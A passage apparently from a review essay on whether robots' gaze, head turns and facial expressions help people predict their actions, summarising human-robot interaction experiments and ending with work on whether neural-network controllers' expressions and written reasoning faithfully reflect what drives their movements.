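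Twenty people predicted the robot's actions from videos that again stopped at different points. The researchers had blurred parts of the robot in some of the videos. Viewers who could see both eyes and head were almost always right. When the eyes were blurred and only the turn of the head was visible, accuracy dropped by about 5 percentage points. With the whole head blurred, viewers had to wait for the arm to move, and even then their accuracy was below 85%.

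Blurring the eyes caused only a small loss, which is encouraging for robots that can only turn their heads. But the head contributed so much partly because the experiment used only three directions, far enough apart for a head turn to distinguish them, and showed each viewer the same six actions many times. The participants also found iCub much easier to read than the human actor. Duarte and colleagues suggest that its black eyes stand out against its white face, and acknowledge that its arm was slower than a person's, which gave viewers more time to use the gaze.

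They present gaze as an alternative to Dragan and Srinivasa's exaggerated arm movements, and doubt that those movements would work as well with six possible goals as with two. The experiment did not test such movements, so it doesn't show which method is better. But gaze has an advantage when objects stand in a row, because a robot can turn its head to face the middle one but can't single it out with a curved reach.

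*Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues, 2025) compared head turns and arm movements more precisely. A humanoid robot, NICO, sat at a touchscreen and indicated one of seven unmarked points on it. In some trials it only turned its head towards the point. In others it moved its arm 60% or 80% of the way there, with or without turning its head too. After a beep, the 28 participants touched the spot they thought the robot was indicating.

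People answered more accurately when they saw only the head's direction than when they saw only an arm that had covered 60% of the distance, but less accurately than when the arm had covered 80%. At both distances, they were more accurate when they saw head and arm together than when they saw either alone. They answered fastest when they saw only the head. All these differences were statistically significant, and they suggest that gaze gives people an early, approximate answer that the arm later refines.

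The types of error support this. When people saw the arm, they tended to misjudge the goal sideways, as if the movement would continue past it. Head direction alone produced no sideways bias, but it was less helpful for judging depth, and people generally thought the robot would stop closer to its own body than it was going to.

Participants answered faster from the head partly because it had already reached its final position, whereas the arm stopped short and they had to extrapolate its movement. However, gaze also arrives first in natural movement. The order of the conditions was only partly balanced. Everyone began with the head alone and finished with the longer arm movements, so practice may have improved the later results, but it cannot explain why people were fastest with the head alone.

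When the arm covered 80% of the distance instead of 60%, the average error fell from 121 to 85 millimetres, which is still about the width of a mug. With errors of that size, a person could tell which part of a table the robot was reaching for, but not reliably which of two adjacent cups. The team also ran trials in which the head and the arm indicated slightly different places, but did not report the results. Those trials could show which cue people trust more.

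### Handing over a bottle

In a handover, a person has to act on their prediction of what the robot will do. For *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) filmed 120 handovers of water bottles between people. In 68% of them, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands. In another 13%, the giver looked there first and then up at the receiver's face.

The researchers programmed a PR2, the robot from the 2011 animations, to imitate both patterns by turning its head. In a third condition, its head stayed pointed at the floor while the arm reached out. They analysed handovers to 96 volunteers. For the timing analysis, they used only each person's first handover, because people reached sooner the second time. The robot's movement took 2.02 seconds.

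| Where the robot looked | When people reached, on average |
|---|---|
| At the floor | 2.54 s |
| At the handover place | 1.91 s |
| At the handover place, then at the person's face | 2.26 s |

When the robot looked at the handover place, people reached for the bottle 0.63 seconds earlier than when it looked at the floor, and on average before its arm had stopped. This was the only significant difference. Adding eye contact appeared to reduce the time saved, perhaps because people paused to return the robot's gaze, but the data are too variable to be sure. People slightly preferred the version with eye contact, but this preference also fell short of conventional significance.

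Moon and colleagues conclude that people learned from the gaze where the handover would take place. But the handover always happened in the same spot, so the study did not measure whether people would reach towards a different place if the robot looked there. All the participants also knew that the robot was going to give them a bottle. The gaze may therefore have prompted them to start moving without helping them predict where the arm would go. Separating the two explanations would require varying the handover spot and recording the direction in which people reach.

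Reaching earlier is not always better. The researchers warn that many robots are programmed to release an object only once the arm has stopped. Someone who grabs it sooner may have to pull hard, and could drop or damage it. A cue that makes people reach sooner therefore has to match when the robot is ready to let go.

Later work somewhat clarified the role of eye contact. In *Impacts of Robot Head Gaze on Robot-to-Human Handovers* (2015), people judged that a robot conveyed the timing of a handover better when it shifted its gaze during the handover than when it kept looking at one thing. This result reflects people's judgement of the cue, not how well they timed their reach.

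Gaze cues also work only if people are looking at the robot's head. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* points out that a handover draws attention to the robot's hand and away from its eyes. The researchers made the robot hold on to the object a little longer than expected, which made people more likely to follow the directions it gave with its gaze. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, twelve people said they had noticed no difference between the handovers, and some comments suggested that people had not looked at the head at all. All the participants were new to the robot. Someone who receives fifty bottles a day from the same robot will probably learn its rhythm and look at its head even less.

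### Teaching a robot that looks back

Gaze can also show that a robot has misunderstood something, so that people can correct it before it acts. Gaze helped in this way in the button experiment with Leonardo. The two versions of the robot differed in their gaze during the teaching, when one only looked straight ahead. Both looked at a button just before pressing it, so the experiment did not test whether such a glance helps people predict a press.

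Breazeal and colleagues counted an average of three errors per session with the responsive robot and six with the other. When they grouped the sessions by number of errors, the responsive robot saved more time in the groups with more errors.

| Errors in the session | Responsive robot | Robot looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64 s | 82 s |
| 2 to 4 | 119 s | 184 s |
| More than 4 | 118 s | 401 s |

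Each row is based on only a handful of sessions, and the worst session had eleven errors with the unresponsive robot and six with the other. Still, the pattern fits the video recordings. People kept pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button, and stopped when the robot looked back at them. If its gaze stayed on the red button when they wanted to name the blue one, some people named the red one first. They adjusted their teaching to what the robot had registered, and so avoided errors that the other group discovered only later.

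The two versions of Leonardo differed in more than gaze. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal came closer to isolating the effect of gaze with Sophie, a simulated robot that learned to cook in a computer-game kitchen. People trained Sophie by reinforcement, giving it rewards, and could also guide it towards an object. Before acting, Sophie looked at the objects involved in the actions it was considering. It looked around for longer when several actions seemed about equally good, so a long look meant that it was uncertain.

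According to the website CogSci Summaries, people who saw this gaze gave Sophie more guidance when it was uncertain and less when it was confident. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's own account of the project, recommends such gaze because people change how they reward a learner as they form a better idea of how it works.

This is the most direct evidence that grounded gaze can change what people do for a good reason. The estimates that determined Sophie's next action also determined where it looked, so its gaze showed the possible next actions and how close the decision was, which a single glance at a goal can't show. Sophie's teachers could also choose when to help, unlike the people who taught NAO its colours. But Sophie existed only on a screen, in a kitchen with few objects, where it was easy to tell what it was looking at. On a real workbench, people would have to work out which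 objects a robot was looking at from glances about as hard to read as Robovie's.

### Gaze that changes behaviour without informing anyone

People may react to a robot's gaze even if it gives them no useful information. Belkaid and colleagues had people play a strategic game against iCub. Just before each choice, the player looked at the robot, which either made eye contact or looked away. Its gaze was unrelated to its next move or the player's best choice, but it still affected players' response times and their brain activity while they were deciding. According to Rüppel and colleagues' summary of the study, players took longer to decide after eye contact. Players whose robot often made eye contact were also less inclined to use a strategy that ignored its moves.

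Belkaid takes this as evidence that gaze has social meaning for people even when nobody has programmed it to communicate. A change in response time therefore does not by itself show that people have read a cue correctly. Among the experiments described so far, the strongest evidence of correct reading comes from those in which people had to identify something correctly, such as the object in the guessing game or the place on NICO's touchscreen. The evidence from the earlier reach for a bottle is more ambiguous. Meaningless gaze may also slow people down when they need to decide, for example if a robot makes eye contact just to be friendly.

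In a more demanding conversation, gaze may have no measurable effect. Rüppel and colleagues asked ten people to play a word game with NAO, which used a language model to speak. The player and the robot had to agree on which words on a board matched a clue. The robot looked mostly at the board in one condition and mostly at the player in the other. When NAO proposed a word, people took an average of 1,378 milliseconds to look at it in the first condition and 1,383 in the second.

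The researchers suggest that the spoken words overshadowed the gaze. That is plausible, because a player who hears a word does not need to see the robot look at it. But the experiment was not a strong test of whether gaze can direct attention. NAO's head alternated between the board and the player's face, and looking at a board full of words does not show which word the robot means. Response times also had a standard deviation of more than a second in each condition, so an experiment with ten people could not have revealed a modest benefit. The researchers acknowledge the small sample, and add that players may have forgotten where the words were and had to search for them.

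The same study measured how much people looked at the robot. In the last fifth of an utterance, they looked at it 27% of the time when asking for confirmation and 21% otherwise. The difference was not significant (p = .10), so it's unclear whether they expected to learn anything from its face. The result fits the pattern that gaze helps most when it supplies information people lack, and least when speech has already provided it.

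### A system that learns to move its eyes

Designers wrote most of these gaze patterns by hand. In *Eye, Robot* (October 2026), Hu, Lyu and colleagues instead train a neural network to generate them for a soft-skinned humanoid head. One part of their system selects where the robot should look, and the other controls how its eyes and neck move to look there.

For the first part, the robot has a camera in each eye, one for close objects and one for distant ones. A vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together, receives the camera image and a transcript of any speech. Its instructions are to choose the person or object that "deserves the most attention" and, if someone has spoken, to write a reply. A faster program tracks the target between the model's decisions.

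The second part learned from webcam recordings of how people move their eyes, head and eyelids. In these recordings, the eyes typically moved about a third of a second before the head. The network takes one second of the robot's recent movement and the planned path of the eyes, and generates coordinated commands for the eyes and neck. A separate component triggers the playback of recorded blinks.

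The system therefore chooses where to look based on what the robot perceives, and imitates human habits in how it moves its gaze. Observers draw conclusions from both. Kismet's visitors, for example, judged its interest by how steadily its eyes followed an object. The new system picks the length of each look at random, between 0.2 and 1 second, regardless of the target's importance or how much the robot still has to find out about it, so a longer look at a person does not mean greater interest.

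An optional setting further weakens the link between gaze and perception. It adds random glances to vary the movement. Each lasts about 0.08 to 0.17 seconds and points up to 34 degrees away from the planned path, horizontally or vertically. In the guessing game, glances of 0.4 seconds were enough to influence people's decisions. Observers might miss these shorter glances, but if they notice one, they could look for an object that the robot never selected.

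The choice of target is somewhat better connected to what the robot does, because the same call to the vision-language model produces both the target and any reply. The gaze may therefore show which person the robot is responding to. The head has no arms, so people cannot use its gaze to predict a physical action such as reaching. The model generates both the target and the reply as text, so it is also uncertain how closely the named target matches the parts of the image that shaped the reply.

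Hu and colleagues tested the movement but not the choice of target. They gave every controller the correct eye path from the recordings and measured how closely its joint angles matched the person's over two seconds. The trained network had a mean squared error of 0.00022 square radians, or a typical error of about 0.8 degrees. A hand-written controller that moved the eyes first and then the head had an error of 0.018 square radians, or about 7.7 degrees. The network reproduced the recorded movements better, but the test doesn't show whether a controller would look at the right person.

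No observers took part in the evaluation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing whether people can infer the robot's attention during a handover or a shared search. Such a test should include targets that the vision-language model chose, even the mistaken ones, and compare the random viewing times with ones that depend on what the robot is doing. The comparison would show whether the random timing, which makes the movement more lifelike, also makes the robot harder to predict.

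## Whether a robot's facial expression helps people predict it

A robot's glance can point to a cup, but a frightened face does not show what frightened the robot or how it will respond. To predict the robot from its face, an observer has to recognize the expression and then work out how a robot in that state will act. Experiments on robot faces have mostly measured only whether people recognize the expression.

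### Recognizing Kismet's expressions

Breazeal showed 17 people colour pictures of Kismet with seven different expressions and asked them to choose the best of ten labels for each. Twelve of the viewers were 12 years old, and none of the five adults had seen the robot before. In a second test, seven people, six of them aged 12, watched video clips in which Kismet also changed its posture, and chose from seven labels. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time with the pictures and 14% with the clips.

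| Expression | Correct, pictures | Correct, video | What the emotion led Kismet to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83% | 86% | Display sorrow |
| Joy | 82% | 57% | Display pleasure |
| Surprise | 82% | 71% | Startle |
| Anger | 76% | 86% | Complain |
| Disgust | 71% | 86% | Withdraw |
| Stern | 54% | not tested | None (not one of the nine emotions) |
| Fear | 47% | 86% | Escape |
| Interest | not tested | 71% | Turn towards the stimulus |

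Most of the mistakes had visible causes. When Kismet looked afraid in the pictures, three people chose "joy" and three chose "surprise". Breazeal attributes the "joy" answers to the robot's mechanics, because the ends of the lips curved up slightly where they met the motors. The wide eyes and raised brows and ears probably suggested surprise. Kismet's knitted brow made its stern face look angry or sorrowful to some viewers.

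Some of these mistakes matter more than others for prediction. Three people mistook disgust for anger, but they would still have known that Kismet disliked something. For the frightened face, three people chose "joy", one chose "accepting" and one chose "interest", so five of the 17 thought the robot welcomed what was happening. Someone who makes that mistake might hold the toy closer and be surprised when Kismet turns away.

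Six of the seven people who watched the clips recognized fear. Movement may have helped, since Kismet cowered when it displayed fear. But the second list of answers was also shorter, without "accepting", "bored" or "stern". With seven viewers, each answer also changes a score by 14 percentage points. Movement did not help with joy, which two people took for interest because the perked ears and attentive eyes made Kismet look expectant.

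### From the emotion to the next action

The last column of the table shows why a high recognition score can be a poor guide to how well people could predict the robot. Viewers of the pictures were best at recognizing sorrow and joy, but in Kismet these emotions led only to a display. They were worst at recognizing fear, which came before an escape. The average across all the expressions, 71% for the pictures and 78% for the clips, gives the same weight to expressions that precede an action and those that don't.

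Live sessions with Kismet came closer to practical use. Five women, aged 23 to 54, praised, scolded, soothed and called to the robot in English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian. One already knew the robot well. Software classified their tone of voice, and the result influenced Kismet's emotions. Breazeal asked the women to signal when they felt they had got each message across.

All five women relied on Kismet's expression to decide when it had "understood". They repeated themselves with variations until the expression changed, and often exaggerated their tone if it showed the wrong one. They also noticed differences in degree, such as between a small smile and a large grin. One woman scolded Kismet until it dipped its head, then continued in a lower and lower voice until it frowned.

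The women used Kismet's face to find out what the robot had registered, much as Leonardo's teachers used its gaze. This was useful, but they were inferring something that had already happened. The woman who kept scolding presumably predicted that the expression would deepen, and it did, but that prediction was only about the face. Nobody asked the women what Kismet would do next, and after a scolding there was little to predict, because sorrow led only to a sad display.

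Breazeal also does not report how often the women's signals agreed with the software's classification, so it is unclear how accurately they read the robot. To find out whether the face helps with prediction, an experimenter could stop Kismet after it looks frightened but before it turns away, and ask people what will happen next. Some of them would have to see the scene with the face covered, because a toy shaken in front of Kismet's eyes is already a good reason to expect the robot to turn away.

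### Whether people's own faces reveal emotion

The case for humanlike expressions rests on the assumption that people can read one another's faces. According to basic-emotion theory, emotions such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a facial signal that people everywhere produce and recognize. The recent review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the best-known evidence. Researchers asked members of a remote community in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in situations such as the death of their child. Americans recognized the expressions with high accuracy.

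*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports less impressive figures for one such study. When 34 American students chose from six emotion words, they were right 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. They did no better than guessing for surprise (27%) and fear (18%).

Posed expressions also show only what people believe they do with their faces. Barrett and colleagues used a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants to find out what people actually do. Most of the studies recorded people's faces during events meant to cause an emotion. The expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional events on average, and its intensity had a correlation of 0.32 with a measure of the emotion. People scowled when angry more often than chance would predict, but they usually did not scowl.

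Inferring the emotion from the face also requires knowing how often the same face appears without the emotion, which most studies did not report. In an invented example, suppose someone is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 19% of those moments. If they also scowl during 1% of the remaining time, then:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.05 × 0.19) / (0.05 × 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.50

If they tend to scowl when concentrating, and so scowl during 5% of the remaining time, the probability falls to 0.17. An observer who knew only the 19% figure could not tell these two people apart.

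Human smiles can be an unreliable sign of happiness. A Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to be a spontaneous sign of happiness. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119, respectively, smiled this way. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone, and whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

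Critics have replied to the meta-analysis rather than the whole review. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) concluded that its data showed no meaningful association between emotions and the predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the same data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found in personality and social psychology.

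Other researchers think the six emotions and their standard faces were too narrow a test. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, to 2,185 videos. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite very large differences between individuals. Keltner and Cordaro, who defend the theory, accept in *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and say that the voice, head, body and touch also carry emotional signals.

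The two sides disagree more about what to compare the numbers with than about the numbers themselves. A correlation of 0.32 means that one measure accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other (0.32² = 0.10). That is a sizeable effect in social psychology, and enough to reject the claim that faces are unrelated to emotion, but someone who sees a single face once will still often misjudge the emotion. Barrett and colleagues ask in their introduction whether a face lets people guess what someone will do next. The evidence on both sides is about what people feel, so it does not settle that question even for humans.

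A robot need not have this weakness. Its designer can make the frightened face appear whenever, and only when, the fear variable is high enough, which would make the face a far better sign of the robot's state than a human face is of a person's. People will still interpret the robot's face out of habit, as they do human faces. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, people in six countries connected 12 patterns of facial movement with closely matching emotion words, including those for anger, fear and joy. A designer can therefore use these patterns as conventional signs in many places, whether or not people make such faces when they feel the emotion.

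But people don't always interpret faces according to this convention. Barrett and colleagues report that people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat. If a robot made that face when it was about to flee, they would expect it to attack. Observers also use the situation to interpret a face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people judged photographs of actors differently when they also read the scene the actor was playing. Similarly, people who recognize a robot's expression on a blank page may interpret it differently when the robot is beside a broken plate.

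### Faces chosen to suit the words

The variables that set Kismet's expression could also make it turn away. Many newer robots mainly talk, and their designers want facial expressions that fit the conversation. In *Xpress*, Antony, Stiber and Huang (2025) had a language model write the expressions for an animated face with 28 controls for features such as the eyes, eyelids, mouth and background colour.

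For storytelling, the system produced a recording of the story and a transcript with the time of each word. GPT-4 divided the transcript wherever the plot or mood changed and described a suitable facial expression for each part. It then turned each description into code that animated the face. Because this took about seven minutes for a 500-word story, the team prepared everything in advance.

Fifteen adults each heard three stories and estimated, on average, that the robot's face suited the story 72% of the time. They rated the fit at 3.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly but significantly above the midpoint. In a separate case study, eight children aged 7 to 11 rated the expressions 4.38 out of 5 on average. One child explained that the face had turned black because the story was in a very dark place.

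These expressions follow the plot of the story the robot is telling. If the hero is afraid, the robot looks afraid, although nothing in its controller is avoiding anything. That is no fault in a storyteller, since listeners know it is performing, but it means the ratings measure how well the face fits the words. One adult said they had to listen to another sentence or two before they understood what an expression was meant to convey, so the face did not help that listener predict the story.

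The conversational version is harder to classify. As a person talked about their day, the system sent their words, five at a time, to a small language model, which chose an emotion and an intensity from a prepared set or left the face unchanged. When the person finished, a larger model wrote the reply and chose an expression to go with it. The robot showed this expression for three seconds, then returned to a neutral face. Fifteen other participants thought the face was appropriate 75% of the time and rated its fit at 3.90 out of 5.

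One of them said the reactions reassured them that the robot was really listening. This was partly justified. If the robot frowned when someone said they had slept badly, its software had transcribed the words and a model had processed them, so the frown was a sign, though only a rough one, that the message had arrived, as a change in Kismet's face was. But the frown was designed to signal concern, and the model that chose it was not the one that wrote the reply, so it did not guarantee that the robot would follow up on the bad night.

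Antony and colleagues did not ask participants what the robot would say or do next, and had no comparison group that saw a neutral or random face. People may have given a fairly good score to any lively face that was not obviously wrong. Several participants complained about the intensity of the expressions, including one who saw a lot of emotion in response to a question about what they had eaten. Such a face would mislead an observer who uses the strength of an expression to judge how much something matters to the robot.

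*Talk, Render, Act* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot whose face is even less connected to its decisions. The robot speaks and gestures, and a separate program animates its digital face using only the sound of its voice. The face starts to move about 38 milliseconds after the speech, so the delay that troubled earlier systems has almost gone. The program can match the face to the sounds and tone of a sentence, but the face would look the same whether the sentence was true or not.

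Twenty people ranked five versions of this robot from least natural (1) to most natural (5) in 12 conversations. The average rank was 1.10 for speech alone and 2.10 for speech with a face. Nearly everyone ranked speech with a face above speech alone, and any version with gestures above both. The rankings do not show whether anyone understood the robot better.

### Emo's early smile

A robot can also match its expression to a person's. Robots that copy a smile usually do so late, which can look insincere. *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024) presents Emo, a robot face with 26 degrees of freedom that learned to predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiled. Emo also learned which motor commands produce which expressions on its own face, so it could start early enough to smile at the same time as the person. According to Yashinski's summary, the team trained Emo on videos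 of people making expressions, and it predicts expressions from subtle changes in the face.

Emo's smile reflects its forecast of the other person's face, so if Emo smiles at someone who is about to grimace, an observer can tell that the forecast was wrong. But the forecast determines only Emo's expression, so the smile doesn't help people predict what Emo will do next. It tells them only that Emo predicted they would smile, and they would have known about their own smile a moment later.

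To smile at the same time as a person, Emo has to predict a facial movement, but it doesn't have to infer how the person feels. The paper suggests that a simultaneous smile feels more genuine because it requires the robot to infer the person's emotional state correctly. But the judo winners show that a smile may depend more on company than on happiness, so Emo could time its smile perfectly with a polite guest who was not enjoying the visit. People would be expecting too much if they took the robot's smile as a sign that it knows how they feel and will act accordingly.

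### Asking people which expressions they expect

In the systems above, the facial expressions come from a designer or a model. Leusmann, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction*, instead asked ordinary people to invent expressions, then tested those expressions on other people. The robot was a small arm with six joints and no face, so the expressions were movements, but the method would also work for a face.

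Sixteen people each answered eight prompts, such as how they would look at an unfamiliar object, show that they were listening, or back away from something scary. They acted out each answer with their own bodies, then moved the robot arm by hand into matching positions, watched it replay the movement and corrected it. All of them treated the end of the arm as a head. The researchers grouped the 128 movements into 13 types and filmed one of each. Online, 260 other people each watched one film and described in their own words what the robot was expressing.

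The table compares how many of the inventors proposed a movement for a given prompt with how many of the viewers' interpretations matched it.

| Movement and intended meaning | Inventors who proposed it | Matching interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Lean back while facing the target (fear) | 69% | 29% |
| Shake the "head" (rejecting what someone says) | 56% | 73% |
| Turn and move away (rejecting what someone says) | 44% | 21% |
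| Lean forward and face one spot (listening to a sound) | 44% | 7% |
| Move around an object while facing it (looking closely) | 38% | 86% |
| Nod (listening to a person) | 38% | 96% |

The movement that the inventors agreed on most was among those that viewers often misunderstood. This matters for designers who plan to ask people what they expect and then build it. The inventors knew about the scary thing because the prompt mentioned it, but the viewers saw only an arm leaning back. The films of the arm looking closely were easier to understand, partly because they showed the object, a Rubik's cube. Leusmann and colleagues also blame missing context for the failure of the listening movements.

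The viewers had no list of answers to choose from, so a 96% match for nodding is stronger evidence of recognition than a similar score on a multiple-choice test. But the scoring was generous, because a nod counted as correct for three prompts: acknowledging information, showing openness and being attentive. A person giving instructions would want to know which of these the robot meant, since a robot that is only being attentive may not have understood. The meaning of a nod also varies between cultures, and the researchers point out that in Bulgaria it signals disagreement.

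None of the filmed movements reflected the robot's state, because it was replaying recorded positions and had no camera. But the movement around an object could easily become a grounded cue. On an arm with a camera at its end, the same path would give the controller new views of the object, and the controller could keep moving the arm until it had identified the object. People would then be right to conclude that the robot was still gathering information, though they might not know whether it was going to pick the object up.

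## Whether cues can be accurate when the controller is a neural network

For a robot arm to circle an object until it has identified the object, its controller has to detect when identification is complete. A hand-built controller could store this in a single variable, but a trained neural network has no variable called "identified" or "unsure". Before its hidden states can drive a cue, someone has to work out what they represent and whether they affect the robot's movements.

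A second problem is that many robots use one model to speak or move the face and another to move the arms. A language model might write "I'll bring you the cup" and supply a cheerful expression while a separately trained policy reaches for a plate. The face would follow the language model exactly but mislead anyone who used it to predict the arm's movement. Many vision-language-action models have a similar division inside them. In π0.5, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert" network with 300 million parameters generates the movement.

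Researchers have looked for usable signals in the hidden states of the language model that generates the robot's speech, in the reasoning that some policies write before they act, and in the outputs of probes trained on the policy's hidden states.

### A face driven by a language model's hidden states

*Emo-H2A* connects a robot face with 29 motors directly to the language model that writes the robot's replies. The method builds on how the model chooses its next word. At each step, the model computes a list of numbers called the final hidden state, h. It also stores a list of the same length for every word in its vocabulary. The model scores each word by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

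The team took a lexicon in which people had rated English words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal and dominance. For valence, they averaged the stored lists of 50 very pleasant words and subtracted the average for 50 very unpleasant ones. This gave them a direction, v, in the space of hidden states:

v = (average of pleasant words − average of unpleasant words) / length of that difference

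They found directions for arousal and dominance in the same way, without training anything. Each time the model produces a word or part of a word, the software scales the hidden state to length 1 and computes:

valence = s × (v · h) + b

The team fitted the constants s and b once, in advance, to bring the result into the range from −1 to +1. The software clips any value outside that range.

Because the model uses the same stored lists to score its next word, valence is, apart from the scaling, the average score of the 50 pleasant words minus the average score of the 50 unpleasant ones. The face looks happier when the pleasant words score higher relative to the unpleasant ones at that moment.

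To turn valence and arousal into a face, the team placed 13 reference points on a plane and labelled each with one of seven expressions, such as happiness or neutral. The closer a reading lies to a point, the more that point counts:

weight of a point = (1 / its squared distance) / (sum of 1 / squared distance over all points)

Suppose only two points matter, and the reading's squared distance is 0.1 from a happy point and 0.3 from a neutral one. The happy point gets a weight of 10 / (10 + 3.33) = 0.75 and the neutral one 0.25. The team had already set the robot's motor positions for each expression, so the face moves to a mixture of 75% happy and 25% neutral.

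Breazeal set Kismet's affect values by hand, whereas here the language model produces them. But people still chose the reference points and the poses. The dominance value isn't used to control the motors, so two replies that differ mainly in dominance will produce much the same expression. Breazeal added stance as a third scale to solve this problem for anger and fear.

### Following a command and revealing a decision

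In the main experiment, the robot acted out 20 replies in front of a camera, and separate software estimated the valence and arousal of its facial expressions. Whenever the commanded valence changed by more than 0.3 within two seconds, the team checked whether the filmed face had changed in the same direction. It had in 87.5% of cases. For arousal, with a threshold of 0.2, the figure was 69.6%. None of the four comparison methods, which included two versions of Xpress, beat chance (50%) on valence.

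The comparison is of limited use because the team scored every method against the motor commands sent by the team's own method. Xpress never received those commands, so its low score shows that its face moved differently, but not that the movements suited the reply less well. The 87.5% measures how well the motors and silicone skin carry out commands. A cue can't be accurate without this, but a face could carry out every command and still show nothing about what the robot will do.

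The method's speed is a clearer advantage, because an expression that appears after a sentence has ended cannot help anyone anticipate that sentence. On a small computer without a graphics processor, the face first moved after 0.96 seconds. Two methods that wait for the whole reply and then use a model to label its emotion took 9.9 and 26.5 seconds on the same computer.

Twenty people also watched silent videos of the robot. In one task, they read a sentence whose mood changed partway through and chose the video that best matched the change. They picked the new method in 83.5% of trials, a version with its commands shuffled in 11.5%, and a fixed expression in 5.0%. In the other task, they recognized 85.5% of the new method's expressions, compared with 90.5% for hand-tuned poses. Because they had read the text first, they were judging whether the face fitted words they already knew, and didn't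 have to work out from the face what the robot would say or do next.

A further experiment tested whether the reading reflects the situation or only the words. The team wrote 200 sets of three short texts, each with a sentence of context followed by a quotation. In the sarcastic version, the speaker makes a positive remark after something bad happens. In the sincere version, the speaker makes the same remark, word for word, after something good happens. In the third version, the speaker responds to the bad event with an openly negative remark. At the end of the text, the model's valence reading was 0.19 lower on average for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one. In 81.5% of the sets, the reading for the sarcastic version was within 0.15 of the reading for the openly negative one. The valence reading for a single positive word, such as "well", was 0.22 lower when the remark was sarcastic.

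The reading therefore depends on more than the current word, but it is less clear whether it reflects an understanding of the situation. The sarcastic and negative texts describe the same bad event, and those words could lower the reading even if the model missed the sarcasm. A fourth version, in which someone says something sincerely positive after a bad event, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

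The hidden state that moves this face also selects the robot's next word, so the face could help a listener sense that a sentence is about to turn gloomy. But the valence reading itself controls only the face, whereas Kismet's fear could also make the robot turn away. If the robot had arms and a separate policy moved them, the face would not show where they were going. The team also plans an optional stage that would soften, delay or suppress expressions when they would be socially inappropriate. That might make the robot more pleasant to be around, but its face would then follow its hidden states less closely.

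### Reasoning that a policy writes down

Some policies generate a short text before each action, a technique called embodied chain-of-thought. A driving model might generate text saying that a fallen tree blocks its lane and the next lane is clear, so it will change lanes. Showing this text on a screen would give people the robot's reasons, which R5's display left out. But a network can compute its movement in a way that doesn't match the reasoning in its text.

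*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning text can be functional without being faithful, for instance if writing any text at all gives the network useful extra computation.

Their definition of faithfulness treats the text as a chain. The model describes the scene (z₁), justifies a move (z₂), states a decision (z₃), and generates a path (a). If o is the camera image, a faithful model satisfies:

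p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Each step depends only on the one before it, so the image can influence the path only through the text. An intervention test checks this by overwriting the decision "lane keeping" with "turn right" and leaving the image unchanged. A faithful model must then produce a path that turns right. If the car stays in its lane, the image has influenced the path without going through the text.

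The definition, taken literally, is too strict for a real car. "Turn right" does not specify how sharply to turn, so the model has to use the image to avoid the kerb. For passengers and pedestrians, it is enough that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes, even if the image determines the details.

Foutter and colleagues consider the intervention test generally impractical as a training objective, so they replace it with five consistency checks: whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. A faithful model would pass all five, but they acknowledge that a model that computes its path some other way and writes a plausible explanation for it would pass too.

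Before building their own system, the researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, an existing family of driving models. One version had learned by imitating drivers, and the other had also gone through reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had predicted the more accurate path. The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where reinforcement learning had also improved the text. But the path often improved when the text had stayed much the same, and sometimes when the text had become worse.

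Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link between text and driving inconclusive. Better driving with unchanged text might mean that the text has no effect on the driving, or that the model has learned to carry out the same decision more precisely. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the text and seeing whether the driving changes, which the comparison did not do.

They then trained a driving model with a reward for consistency. The reward came from Pinocchio, a smaller model trained to imitate the consistency judgements of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows results for about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany, with Gemini as the judge.

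| Training | Path error | Passed all five checks | Path fitted the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Plus reward for path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Plus reward for path accuracy and human-like reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Plus reward for path accuracy and consistency (Pinocchio) | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

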